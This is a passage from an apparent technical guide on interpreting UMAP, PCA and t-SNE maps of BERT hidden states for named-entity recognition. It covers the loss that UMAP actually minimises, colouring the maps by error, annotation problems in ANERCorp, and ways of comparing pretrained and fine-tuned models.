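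### The loss that the software minimises

Negative sampling was meant to be a faster route to the same result. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what it minimises on average, and the answer is a different loss. The attraction is as stated. The repulsion between tokens i and j, which should have a weight of 1 − w, has this weight instead:

(dᵢ + dⱼ) m / (2n)

Here dᵢ is the total weight of token i's links, m is the number of random tokens per pull, and n is the number of tokens in the data set. With the default settings, dᵢ is close to 3.9 and m is 5. For the 25,008 words of the ANERCorp test set the formula gives about 0.0008, where the stated loss has a value close to 1 for nearly every pair. (The formula assumes that the randomly drawn token moves as well. In the standard software it stays put, as *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes, but Damrich and Hamprecht saw no qualitative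 difference when they changed this.)

Such weak repulsion changes the closeness that each pair of linked tokens is heading for. The loss for a single pair is now lowest at:

v* = w / (w + (dᵢ + dⱼ) m / (2n))

Unlinked pairs still have a target of 0. For linked pairs, the denominator is barely larger than w, so the target is close to 1 whatever the weight. The table applies the formula to three weights from the worked example, using the default settings and two dataset sizes.

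| Weight in the graph | Target in the stated loss | Target with 25,008 tokens | Target with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.991 | 0.82 |

The pair with a weight of 0.09, which would settle 2.9 apart under the stated loss, now has its lowest loss at a distance of about 0.06. The weighting of neighbours by ρ and σ has nearly disappeared, and the layout depends mainly on whether two tokens are linked at all. The weights still have some effect, because UMAP selects heavier links more often and these links outweigh lighter ones when they pull a token in different directions.

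Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*. They inverted the weights, so that each cell was linked most strongly to the farthest neighbour in its list and most weakly to the nearest. The map looked much the same, and they considered it slightly better.

They also had UMAP make a two-dimensional map of data that was already two-dimensional: 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring. They used the ring itself as the starting layout, so an ideal method would have left the points where they were. UMAP kept the circle but squeezed the width of the band almost to a line. Similarly, one type of cell in the worm data spread out in two dimensions in a PCA plot but shrank nearly to a line in the UMAP map. The same process can produce tight clusters and thin strands on a map of hidden states, even if the tokens vary a good deal in the full space.

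Minimising the stated loss would not give a better picture. On the ring data, a layout in which all points fly infinitely far apart has a loss of about 63,000, compared with about 70,000 for UMAP's own result, so minimising the loss would favour the useless layout. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) also reports that the stated loss leads to too much repulsion in practice. For the ANERCorp test set, total repulsion under the stated loss would outweigh total attraction by several thousand to one. Sampling brings the two to the same order of magnitude, and Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that this accidental balance is why UMAP produces readable maps. That explanation is tentative, but the loss they derived closely matches the values they recorded while the software was running.

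The map depends mostly on which tokens have links, so the choices from the previous section matter more. Standardising the coordinates, changing the distance measure or removing some tokens can change the links. The number of tokens also matters, because n appears in the formula. A map of 1,000 sampled tokens has about 25 times as much repulsion per pair as a map of the whole test set at the same settings, so the two can differ in tightness even if the sample is representative.

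### What n_neighbors and min_dist change

The two main settings act at different stages. The value of n_neighbors determines the graph, while min_dist affects only how UMAP draws it.

McInnes and his co-authors illustrate both with points scattered at random through a solid cube. Each point's three coordinates also set its amounts of red, green and blue, so neighbouring points have similar colours. The cube contains no clusters, so any clump on the map must come from the method or from chance. At low values of n_neighbors, the maps still show structure, because random points are never perfectly even and a small neighbourhood picks up the accidental gaps and clumps. The paper compares this to seeing constellations among the stars. The effect weakens as the number of points grows.

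umap-learn's *Basic UMAP Parameters* repeats the demonstration with 800 random points in four dimensions. At n_neighbors = 2, which links each point to a single other point, the map consists of short chains and isolated points. At 20 it gives a fair overview of how the colours relate. At 200, a quarter of the data, the broad arrangement is clear but individual points no longer sit next to their closest match.

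For a map of entity tags, the size of the smallest group gives a rough upper limit for n_neighbors. The test set has 235 miscellaneous names. At n_neighbors = 200, the neighbour list for the first word of one of these names is very likely to include words with other tags, because avoiding them would require nearly all the other miscellaneous first words to be in the list. Very low values bring back the constellation problem. Trying 10, 30 and 100 covers a reasonable range, and a cluster that appears only at 10 is suspect.

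Redrawing the map is quick. In a 2018 benchmark by the method's inventors, UMAP took 87 seconds on a laptop to map 70,000 images of 784 numbers each. That is nearly three times as many vectors as the ANERCorp test set has words.

McInnes and his co-authors call min_dist an essentially aesthetic setting. If two linked points are 0.5 apart on the map and min_dist is 0.1, the target curve gives them a closeness of exp(−0.4), or 0.67, and moving them together would increase it. If min_dist is 0.8, their closeness is already 1, and moving them together would barely change it. Raising min_dist therefore turns dense clumps into looser, more even clouds. Points can still end up closer together than min_dist, which the documentation describes as the minimum distance between them, because the fitted curve only approximates the target.

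Changing min_dist does not alter the graph, so a cluster that looks convincing at 0.0 and disappears at 0.5 has the same links in both maps. The default is 0.1 in umap-learn but 0.01 in uwot, a widely used R version, according to its manual page, *Dimensionality Reduction with UMAP*. Two maps made with "default settings" may therefore differ in how tightly they pack points.

Two other options can change a map of hidden states without leaving any visible sign:

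- **Labels.** The fitting function in umap-learn accepts an optional list of labels. If a researcher passes the entity tags, UMAP uses them to build the graph and draws tokens with the same tag together. Such a map cannot be evidence that the model separates the tags.
- **Random seed.** The neighbour search and the sampling both involve chance, so repeated runs differ. Setting random_state makes a run repeatable, at the cost of speed, because umap-learn then stops running the layout in parallel.

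### PCA and t-SNE as alternatives

PCA works without a graph. It finds the direction in the full space along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. If u₁ and u₂ are these directions, as vectors of length 1, and h is a hidden state after subtracting the mean, the token's position on the plot is:

(u₁·h, u₂·h)

A PCA plot projects the data onto a plane. This can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two tokens that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Tokens that overlap on the plot may still be well separated in a direction it leaves out. Unlike the axes of a UMAP map, which have no meaning, each PCA axis is a weighted sum of the 768 coordinates, and the weights show which coordinates contribute most.

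Two PCA directions can miss much of the structure in the data. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) compared six methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two PCA directions captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blur. UMAP and t-SNE produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games.

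Those vectors were paragraph representations from a general-purpose model, so PCA may do better on the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier. With nine tags, the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between nine scores, so at most eight directions in the full space affect them. If fine-tuning has stretched the hidden states along those directions, the leading PCA axes may show some of the tags clearly. Two axes will rarely show all nine, so it helps to plot the third and fourth too and to state each axis's share of the variance.

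t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, is a close relative of UMAP. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities that the point would pick each of the others as a neighbour. A setting called perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, plays the role of n_neighbors. t-SNE then computes similar probabilities for the points on the map and moves the points until the two sets match as well as possible. UMAP scores each pair separately, while t-SNE makes its probabilities add up to 1 over the whole map.

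UMAP and t-SNE plots look different mainly because the two methods balance attraction and repulsion differently. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) places both methods on one scale from strong attraction to strong repulsion and attributes UMAP's position to negative sampling. UMAP has stronger attraction, so its clusters are more compact and have wider gaps between them. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller groups, such as individual countries within the world countries topic.

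De Bodt and colleagues also scored the methods on four data sets. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlation between distances on the plot and in the original space. On a data set of 23,800 cells from the mouse brain, PCA showed three major classes of cell, while UMAP and t-SNE showed about a dozen families with no sign of which belonged to the same class.

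The best first plot depends on the question:

| Question | First plot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few coordinates or extreme tokens dominate the data? | PCA | The weights on each axis identify the coordinates |
| How do the broad groups relate to one another? | PCA | It preserves large distances better |
| Which individual tokens lie next to a particular error? | t-SNE | It keeps more of each token's nearest neighbours |
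| Does a large set of tokens fall into groups that match the tags? | UMAP | It separates larger groups clearly and runs quickly |
| Where would new tokens fall on an existing map? | UMAP or PCA | Both can place new vectors without starting again |

For a fine-tuned entity model, a PCA plot takes seconds to make and can reveal a problem with outlier dimensions before anyone interprets the UMAP map. If a cluster also appears in PCA, that is some evidence for it, because PCA does not use nearest neighbours. Agreement between UMAP and t-SNE is weaker evidence, because both start from the same nearest neighbours and a poor choice of distance would distort both maps in the same way.

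## Colouring the points by label and by error

UMAP computes a map from the hidden states alone, unless the researcher passes it labels. It outputs a pair of coordinates for each token, and the researcher adds colour afterwards, so the same map can be recoloured any number of times without moving its points. The coordinates and the labels must be in the same order. If a script removes padding from the vectors but not from the list of tags, the colours shift on to the wrong tokens. Highlighting the full stops is a quick way to check the order, because they usually lie close together, as they do on Younes's Arabic map.

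Some variants of UMAP use the model's output. DeepView measures the distance between two vectors partly by how much a classifier's predicted probabilities change along the straight line between them. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) applies DeepView to BERT text classifiers. In one test, BERT's pretrained weights were left fixed and only a head was trained. With plain cosine distance, a vote among a point's five nearest neighbours on the map disagreed with the model's prediction 27% of the time. When the predictions were given a weight of one fifth in the distance, disagreement fell to 2%. This is a reasonable way to bring out the information a head uses. But because the predictions helped to place the points, colouring the map by predicted label cannot show that the hidden states form those groups by themselves.

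### What each colouring asks

| Colour by | Question |
|---|---|
| True label | Do tokens with the same correct tag lie together? |
| Predicted label | Which tag does the model assign in each part of the map? |
| Agreement of the two | Where are the errors? |
| Error category | Do errors of one kind lie in one place? |
| Confidence | Where is the model unsure? |
| Loss | Where does the model disagree most strongly with the annotators? |

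A map of the last layer usually looks tidier when coloured by predicted labels than by true ones. The classification head computes its predictions from the same hidden states that UMAP maps, so tokens with similar vectors tend to get the same prediction, right or wrong. Even a poor model can therefore produce clean regions when the points are coloured by predicted label.

Confidence and loss are easy to confuse. Younes defines confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any tag. Loss, the penalty used in training, depends only on the probability the model gives to the annotators' tag. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.95 for O and 0.03 for B-LOC. Its confidence is 0.95 whichever tag the annotators chose. The loss is about 0.05 if they chose O and about 3.5 if they chose B-LOC. When confidence and loss are both high, the model has given a high probability to a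 different tag from the annotators', and either tag may be wrong.

T3-Vis, the tool by Li and colleagues, uses hue for categories and saturation for continuous values such as loss. Most tokens have a loss near zero and a few have a very large one, so a linear colour scale gives nearly every point the same shade. Biologists have a similar problem with noisy measurements on UMAP plots of cells, and *An atlas of cells in the human tonsil* cuts off the lowest and highest percentile of the values in some of its plots. Capping the loss scale in the same way makes the middle of the range visible, but the caption needs to give the cap.

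### Categories of error

A model can give an entity the wrong boundaries, the wrong type or both. It can also miss an entity or invent one. The examples below come from Younes's thesis, except for the missed entity, which uses the sentence about British lamb.

| Category | Annotators | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | "New York City" is a location | "New York" is a location |
| Type | "Apple" is an organisation | "Apple" is a miscellaneous name |
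| Boundary and type | "New York City" is a location | "New York" is a person |
| Missed entity | "EU" is an organisation | No entity |
| Invented entity | No entity | "the" is a location |

Younes calls missed entities exclusion errors and invented ones inclusion errors. The 2026 paper has no combined category and defines a type error as any overlapping span with the wrong type, so the third example would count as a type error there.

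These categories describe whole entities, while each point on the map is a single token. In the boundary example, the model tags "New" and "York" correctly but gives "City" an O instead of I-LOC. On a map that colours tokens by their own errors, two of the three points appear correct and the third looks like a missed entity. A caption should therefore state whether the colours refer to tokens or entities.

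The scoring mode can also change a prediction's category. In one Arabic sentence, the annotators tagged the name "Hayam" as I-PER and the model predicted B-PER. The lenient mode counts the prediction as correct, but the strict mode discards the annotators' tag and so counts the model's correct answer as an invented entity.

Most of the Arabic model's false negatives are missed entities, and boundary errors are the next most common. The English model more often finds the entity but gives it the wrong type, especially when the entity is an organisation. Missed entities should appear on a map as entity-coloured points among the O tokens, and wrongly typed entities as points of one entity colour inside the region of another.

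### Colour for the label and shape for correctness

DeformAR's main plots use colour for the correct tag and shape for whether the prediction was correct, with circles for right and diamonds for wrong. For example, a diamond in the B-MISC colour among circles in the B-LOC colour is the first word of a miscellaneous name that the model tagged wrongly and that lies near locations on the map. The shape does not show which tag the model predicted, so a second copy of the map coloured by predicted tag is useful.

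DeformAR also uses diamonds, larger and outlined in black, for points the user has selected in a linked plot. A screenshot needs a legend to distinguish the two kinds of diamond. Clicking a tag in the legend hides its points. Hiding O removes most of the clutter, but it can make the other tags look more separate than they are, as undersampling O does.

DeepView instead colours the background by the class the model would predict in each area, with stronger colour for greater certainty, and colours each point by its true label. A ring around a point means that the model's prediction for that input differs from the class shown by the background. The ring therefore marks an error in the plot's background and does not by itself mean that the model's prediction is wrong.

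### What DeformAR's errors turned out to be

Both the Arabic and English maps have diamonds among the B-LOC circles. The annotators gave these words another tag, such as B-MISC or O, but their position suggests that the model represents them like the first words of place names. If the model also predicted B-LOC for them, that is expected, since a linear head tends to give similar vectors the same tag. The map shows which words the model confuses with locations, but finding the cause requires reading the text.

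In one Arabic error, for example, the tokeniser splits the word for "Catalonian" and leaves "Kat" as its core token. The annotators tagged it O, but the model predicted B-LOC. Younes searched for other occurrences of "Kat" and found the most similar one in the training data in "State of Katanga", where it is tagged B-LOC. The shared token is a plausible cause of the error, although one matching example does not prove it. The map did not show this connection, because the token lay among other O tokens.

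**Displaced words.** On the Arabic map, a dense group of points some distance from the main body of O tokens contained many missed entities, and their concentration suggested a common cause. When Younes read the sentences, many began with a word unrelated to the rest, such as the name of a country. One began with a token that Younes translates as "brand", tagged as a person. A text search of the original ANERCorp found that word in a different sentence. It had been moved while CAMeL Lab was preparing the standard version.

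The model's confidence on these errors was often above 0.9, with a loss above 7, meaning it gave the annotators' tag a probability below 0.001. The annotators had tagged the word in its original sentence, but the model saw it in another, which can make a model look badly calibrated. The traced examples show that the corpus contains displaced words, but not how many of the group's errors have this cause or how the displacement happened. Younes suggests a partly automatic correction step or faulty sentence splitting. The researchers who revised ANERCorp had already noticed that the first words of many sentences were hard to label, so these are unlikely to be isolated cases.

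**Correct O tokens among the names.** Younes also found words that both the annotators and the model tagged O but that lay among the B-PER tokens in the plot. An error count would not include these words. Their position suggested that they were names with the wrong annotation, and one sentence supports this. Both the annotators and the model tagged the name "Ali" as O, but the model tagged the next word I-PER, as if a name had already begun.

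The 2026 paper attributes the pattern to inconsistent annotation. In the training data, the same token is tagged O more than 200 times and B-PER fewer than 50 times. But according to Younes's thesis, the Arabic words for "Ali" and "on" differ only in two dots under the last letter, and writers often add the dots to both. Many of the tokens tagged O could therefore be the preposition "on", for which O is correct. Someone would have to read the sentences to determine how many labels are wrong.

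A third word, *Albadiya*, meaning the desert region, lay among the B-LOC tokens. It occurs once in the training data and three times in the test data, always with the tag O, so the annotation is consistent, though the word arguably should count as a location. The model predicted O but assigned B-LOC a noticeable probability. A correctly predicted O token can lie in an entity region because of an annotation error, a shared spelling or a debatable guideline.

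Younes interprets these cases as a conflict inside the model: the hidden state encodes the word's meaning, while the output layer reproduces the annotators' habits. But the output layer's only input is the hidden state, so if it predicts O, that state must score higher for O than for B-PER, wherever UMAP has placed the point. A token close to the boundary between the two tags would explain the same observation.

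On the English map, some occurrences of "Japan" and "Brussels" lie far from the main B-LOC region. The two sentences Younes shows for "Japan" come from sports results, and each consists of a rank, a player's name, a country and a number of points. This format explains the separate group better than a failure by the model to recognise "Japan" as a place. Younes finds it notable that the group formed even though the sentences were shuffled during training, but shuffling doesn't change the word order within a sentence, and each line of results contains the whole pattern.

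### Mislabelled texts and model failures

A misclassified point's position on the map can help in deciding which errors to read first. In a case study of T3-Vis, researchers used the tool to inspect a BERT-based model that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. They used t-SNE to plot each document as one point. Misclassified documents far from the cluster of correctly predicted ones were often mislabelled, while those inside a cluster more often pointed to a failure of the model. In one failure, the model classified a business text about available jobs as sport because the text listed "hockey player" and "football player" among the job titles.

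Li and colleagues give no counts for either group, so the case does not show how reliable the rule is. The rule also transfers poorly to DeformAR's tokens, where the displaced words formed a dense group of their own and the untagged "Ali" lay inside a cluster of names. Distance from a cluster can help a researcher decide which errors to read first, but reading only the distant ones means missing some faulty labels.

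Muttenthaler (2020), in *Subjective Question Answering*, measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of the true answer in BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions. In the top three layers, these tokens were closer together on average when the model found the answer than when it did not. This average difference does not identify the cause of an individual error.

### How colour misleads

A map of the whole ANERCorp test set has 25,008 points. Drawn as circles 6 pixels wide, they would need about 707,000 pixels to avoid overlapping, but a plot of 800 by 800 pixels has only 640,000. UMAP also crowds most points into a few regions, so some hide others. *Gatherplot* (2023) warns that this overplotting can lead viewers to wrong conclusions about the data.

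The drawing order determines which points remain visible. Datashader's *Plotting Pitfalls* shows that the same two categories can look very different depending on which the software draws first. Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *How to deal with overplotting without being fooled* gives a UMAP example in which the software draws points in the order of the data, so later grey dots cover earlier blue ones. Because most words are tagged O, a map that draws O last can hide a large share of the missed entities.

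Drawing the errors last can make a region with few errors look full of them, because one diamond marking an error can cover dozens of correct predictions. The tonsil atlas uses a similar method to make weak signals visible, plotting cells in order of their expression level. A random order is fairer for judging proportions, and a second panel with the errors on top can help readers find them.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. Transparent points show where many overlap, but their colours mix. Smaller points overlap less, but *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) notes that point size affects how well people can tell colours apart. Dividing the map into hexagons avoids overlap. *escheR*, a plotting package for biological data, describes a version that gives each hexagon its most common label. This would hide many errors, because a hexagon with 10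 errors among 60 tokens would appear entirely correct. Shading each hexagon by its share of errors keeps them visible, and a printed number or the hexagon's outline can show how many tokens it contains.

*PixelatedScatter* (2025), a method for drawing very large scatter plots, treats rare classes specially because they can end up with no pixels in a dense region if pixels are allocated strictly in proportion to the number of points.

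Colour also affects where people see groups. Two colours on a continuous cloud of points can look like two clusters. Colour may also affect judgements of density. In a pilot test for *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (2020), one participant reported that a salient colour may have had this effect, and the researchers switched to a single colour for that part of the main study. One comment is weak evidence, but it takes little effort to print the map in grey and outline the visible groups before adding the tags. Colouring the map once with randomly shuffled tags shows roughly how much pattern people see in noise.

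Many errors in a region do not mean that the model does badly there. The counts for the first words of organisation names show the problem:

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Words tagged B-ORG in the test set | 450 | 1,661 |
| Missed or given another tag | 95 | 138 |
| Share wrong | 21.1% | 8.3% |

The English map has more B-ORG diamonds, but the Arabic model gets B-ORG words wrong two and a half times as often. If a region seems to have many errors, the researcher should calculate the error rate across all its tokens and compare it with the rate for the same tags elsewhere on the map.

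The overall look of a coloured map is also a poor guide to accuracy. *iGAiVA* (2024) shows a t-SNE plot of messages to an IT help desk in which one class is broken into many small clusters and another is widely scattered, yet the model classified both fairly well. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) reports an informal test in which the researchers' colleagues looked at t-SNE and UMAP plots of four image classifiers, three with an accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%. They picked out the bad one about half the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing but too unreliable for judging a model.

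### Recolouring by word, position and source

In each of DeformAR's cases, something other than the entity tag explained the group. A researcher can look for such explanations systematically by recolouring the same map.

| Colour by | What it can reveal | Example from DeformAR |
|---|---|---|
| Word | A cluster made of one frequent word | Full stops |
| Core token | Different words with the same first piece | "Kat" in "Catalonian" and "Katanga" |
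| Position in the sentence | Problems at sentence boundaries | Displaced first words |
| Source sentence or article | A shared format or topic | "Japan" in sports results |

Word and core token need separate colourings because different words can share a core token once they are split. In the Arabic data, the 4,069 distinct entity words had only 3,445 distinct core tokens. A palette doesn't have enough distinguishable colours for thousands of words, so it is best to colour the ten most frequent words in the group under study and leave the rest grey.

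Two colours are enough to begin with for position, one for the first word of each sentence and one for all others. For the source, colouring by row number works well on ANERCorp, because the test set is a continuous stretch of the corpus and neighbouring rows usually come from the same article. A group in a single shade then probably comes from one article or a few. For cell data, *CyTOF workflow* recommends splitting a map by sample to see whether the same groups of cells appear in every sample. The equivalent for text is one panel per article or news topic. If a supposed cluster of locations appears only in the sports pages, the way those pages are written probably explains it.

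Counting tokens makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a group has 60 tokens, of which 45 are the first word of a sentence and 20 have the tag B-LOC. If first words make up 4% of the whole map and B-LOC tokens 3%, then first words are about 19 times as common in the group as on the whole map, and B-LOC tokens about 11 times. First words also make up three quarters of the group, compared with one third for B-LOC tokens, so position in the sentence is the better explanation to pursue.

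The effects of word and tag are harder to separate, because a word such as "Egypt" nearly always has the same tag. Words that occur with several tags are the most informative. Younes shows one "Ali" tagged B-PER and one "on" tagged O, spelled identically, with the two dots, in the same small group on the Arabic map. For these two tokens, the spelling explains the position better than the tag does.

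## Comparing the pretrained and the fine-tuned model

A map of the fine-tuned model alone does not show which groups come from fine-tuning, because the pretrained model may already have had them. Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because two UMAP maps do not share a coordinate system.

### Maps from before and after

Younes made two maps for each language by running UMAP separately on the last layer of the pretrained model and of the fine-tuned one. Neither pretrained map separates the entity tags. Names and ordinary words are densely packed together, and the groups that stand out are mostly markers, punctuation, numbers and repeated words. The end markers form a cluster far from everything else on the Arabic map, and the full stops form a small separate cluster on the English map.

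After fine-tuning, tokens with the same tag form clearer groups in both languages, though the English groups are tighter. On the Arabic map, organisations, miscellaneous names and O tokens still overlap, which fits the Arabic model's low F1 on the first two. Some tokens also appear in unexpected places, such as one for "Allah", tagged B-MISC, that lies among the Arabic end markers.

The English cluster of full stops disappears in the fine-tuned model's map. Younes suggests that fine-tuning merged the full stops into the other O tokens. That is plausible, since the head needs only one region for O, but two separate maps are weak evidence for it. A direct check is to count how many of each full stop's nearest neighbours in the full space are also full stops, before and after fine-tuning.

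The later pieces of split words moved too. Before fine-tuning, those in Arabic gathered in the middle of the map. Afterwards, in both languages, they lay in the same regions as the core tokens of their words, although they had no labels of their own. In the last layer, neither the head nor any other token uses a later piece's hidden state, so the training loss does not depend on it. These vectors moved because every token passes through the same weights, which training had changed to suit the core tokens. (If Younes instead used the rule in the 2026 paper's appendix, which gives later pieces I tags, the movement would be a direct result of training.)

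Pretrained models may contain information about names even though their maps lack the tag groups. Devlin and colleagues' results with fixed weights showed that English BERT, at least, has this information, but it does not dominate the distances that UMAP uses.

An earlier comparison of BERT before and after fine-tuning controlled for the word by including correct and incorrect uses of the same words. Kaneko, Mita and colleagues (2020), in *Encoder-Decoder Models Can Benefit from Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to detect grammatical errors in learners' English. They plotted last-layer hidden states for the comma and seven common words ("the", "in", "to", "of", "a", "for" and "is"). Learners had misused each more than 50 times in the development data, and the researchers added an equal number of correct uses.

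In the pretrained model, the points grouped by word, with correct and incorrect uses mixed together. In the fine-tuned model, correct and incorrect uses lay on different sides of the plot, and the correct ones still formed eight groups. Both sides contain the same eight words, so word identity cannot explain the split. But the correct uses came from corrected versions of the learners' sentences, which also lack other mistakes, so the split may partly reflect the quality of the whole sentence. The paper also does not name the projection method, which makes distances on the plot hard to interpret.

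### Why two separate maps have different coordinates

UMAP's loss depends only on the distances between points on the map, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map doesn't change the loss. If location tokens lie at the top left before fine-tuning and at the bottom right afterwards, the difference may have nothing to do with the model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *2-MAP* that several layouts of the same clusters can be equally good. They add that UMAP can always lower its loss by pushing unlinked groups further apart, so a wider gap after fine-tuning does not measure greater separation.

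Repeated runs also differ by chance, although umap-learn's *UMAP Reproducibility* describes the method as relatively stable. A useful control is to map the pretrained vectors several times with different random seeds. If the full stops form an island in only half of those maps, the lack of an island in the fine-tuned map is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed their vectors.

Some comparisons between separate maps are still reasonable because they do not depend on either map's position or orientation. A researcher can check whether the same tokens lie together in both maps, or whether a tag forms one group or several. The answers are hypotheses about the full-dimensional space.

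### One map for both models

A joint fit places the points from both models in one set of coordinates. The researcher stacks the two sets of vectors into one table, with two rows per token, and runs UMAP once. But UMAP then also measures distances between vectors from different models, and those distances can mislead.

Suppose the second model's vectors are an exact rotated copy of the first's. Three tokens in two dimensions are enough to show the problem:

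| Token | First model | Second model (rotated by 90°) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| B | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| C | (11, 0) | (0, 11) |

Within each model, A is 1 away from both B and C, and B and C are 1.41 apart. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so separate fits would produce the same neighbour graph for both models, apart from small errors in the approximate search. The closest pair of tokens from different models is 13.5 apart, so in a joint fit every token's nearest neighbours would be in its own model. With realistic numbers of tokens, the graph would split into two disconnected parts, one per model.

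Two models can form separate islands on a joint UMAP plot even if they behave identically. If the second model's hidden states are the first model's rotated by R, each hidden state h becomes Rh. If the first model's head has weights W and the second's has weights WRᵀ, both give the same scores, because WRᵀRh = Wh. Separate islands therefore show that the models use different coordinates, but not that they organise the tokens differently.

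Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but a shift is more plausible. If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every hidden state, the distances between them stay the same, and the head can cancel the shift by changing its bias from b to b − Wc. A large enough shift will still separate the two models' points into two islands in the joint plot. Subtracting each model's mean before the joint fit removes a shift but not a rotation.

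A rotation needs a further step, known as orthogonal Procrustes alignment. After centring both sets of vectors, the researcher finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises the total squared distance between matching tokens:

Σ ‖Rh′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the pretrained and fine-tuned hidden states of token i. In the example this recovers the original points exactly. In 768 dimensions, R has 294,528 free parameters, so it can fit accidental patterns in a small sample. Estimating R on half of the sentences and plotting the other half guards against this. R does not change the distances between hidden states within each model, so it cannot create a separation between tags.

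Even after alignment, a joint map differs from two separate maps. A token's two copies may appear in each other's neighbour lists, leaving fewer links to other tokens from the same model. Joint fits work best when the two sets of vectors are already similar, as in the lower layers or at neighbouring checkpoints of one training run.

### Projecting one model into the other's map

A researcher could fit UMAP on the pretrained vectors and then add the fine-tuned ones, because umap-learn can place new vectors on an existing map. The guide *embedding new data* explains that the software finds each new vector's nearest neighbours among the vectors already on the map and uses those links to position the new point.

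The new points can therefore attach only to old ones, however distant. In the rotated example, B is the closest first-model point to each of the three second-model points. If UMAP used one neighbour per point, it would place all three on or near B, and they would seem to have collapsed together even though their arrangement is identical to the first model's.

umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP* assumes that the new vectors have the same overall distribution as the old ones. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, a guide to a version of UMAP that trains a neural network to do the placing, acknowledges that this is not always true. For fine-tuned vectors on a pretrained map there is little reason to expect it. Projection suits a different task, such as adding test tokens to a map of training tokens from the same model.

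### Aligning two maps

Aligned methods give each model its own map but keep matching points near each other. Liu and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the two UMAP losses:

C = C_A + C_B + α Σ ‖y_Aᵢ − y_Bᵢ‖

The first two terms are the ordinary losses for models A and B, and y_Aᵢ and y_Bᵢ are the positions of token i on the two maps. UMAP never compares one model's high-dimensional vectors with the other's, so the two maps can coincide even if one set of vectors is a rotated copy of the other.

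The strength of the penalty, α, is hard to choose. Liu and colleagues aligned maps of two artificial data sets in 100 dimensions, one made of four separate clusters and the other a random walk. With α at 0.01, the maps no longer represented the data accurately. To choose α, they run ordinary UMAP ten times on each data set and record the mean and standard deviation of the loss. They then start with α at 0.1 and divide it by ten until the aligned maps' loss is less than one standard deviation above the mean. (For this comparison they use a modified loss that ignores the endless pushing apart of unlinked groups.) For the clusters and the random walk, this made α so small that the maps were hardly aligned at all, which is correct because the two data sets have nothing in common.

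umap-learn includes a related method, AlignedUMAP. The user supplies the two tables and a list of matching rows, which for a before-and-after comparison pairs each token with itself. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* warns that stronger alignment lowers the quality of the individual maps. The setting to report is `alignment_regularisation`.

Aligning two UMAP maps can reduce their quality only slightly. *Manifold-aligned Neighbor Embedding* (2022) reports a test on 44,808 cells from the mouse retina, split into two sets with 10,000 cells in common. When the sets were mapped separately with UMAP, the mismatch between the shared cells was 0.83. AlignedUMAP reduced it to 0.05, while trustworthiness, a score that falls when a map shows false neighbours, went from about 0.949 to 0.948. But the shared cells had identical vectors in both sets, which makes alignment much easier than it would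 be for two different models.

Alignment also does not correct UMAP's ordinary distortions. In *LayerFlow*, Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) used AlignedUMAP to follow the word "post", in its various senses, through BERT's layers. In the early layers, the maps showed distinct clusters, but clustering the full vectors found only one group and a few outliers. When they drew lines between each point and its true nearest neighbours, many lines ran from one cluster to another.

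In aligned maps, the alignment penalty pulls the two copies of a token together. If a token changes groups despite this pull, the move is better evidence of a real change than the same move between separate maps. Staying in place is weaker evidence of stability, because the penalty may have held the token there.

A simpler option is to make two separate maps and rotate one onto the other. glass-box-umap's *Comparison to UMAP* does this with Procrustes alignment in two dimensions, allowing rotation and reflection but not scaling. This corrects a map that is upside down. It cannot help if persons lie between locations and organisations in one map but locations lie in the middle in the other, since neither rotation nor reflection changes which group is in the middle.

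The umap-learn guide also suggests starting the second map from the final positions of the first. This often gives similar layouts, but the groups may keep the same arrangement only because both maps share a starting point.

For a figure that shows both models, aligned maps with a weak penalty are usually the best choice. Publishing the unaligned maps as well lets readers see whether alignment has changed which tokens group together.

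### Why fine-tuning separates the tags

Clearer tag groups in the last layer are what anyone should expect from training a linear head. The training loss for a token with correct tag y depends on how far the score z for that tag exceeds the other scores:

L = log(1 + Σₖ exp(−(z_y − zₖ)))

The sum runs over the eight wrong tags. If the correct tag leads all of them by 2, the model already predicts it, with a probability of 0.48, but the loss is 0.73. A lead of 5 reduces the loss to 0.05, and a lead of 10 to 0.0004. Training therefore continues to widen the lead after the prediction is correct.

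The derivative of the loss shows which way this pushes the hidden state. The direction that reduces the loss fastest is

w_y − Σₖ pₖwₖ

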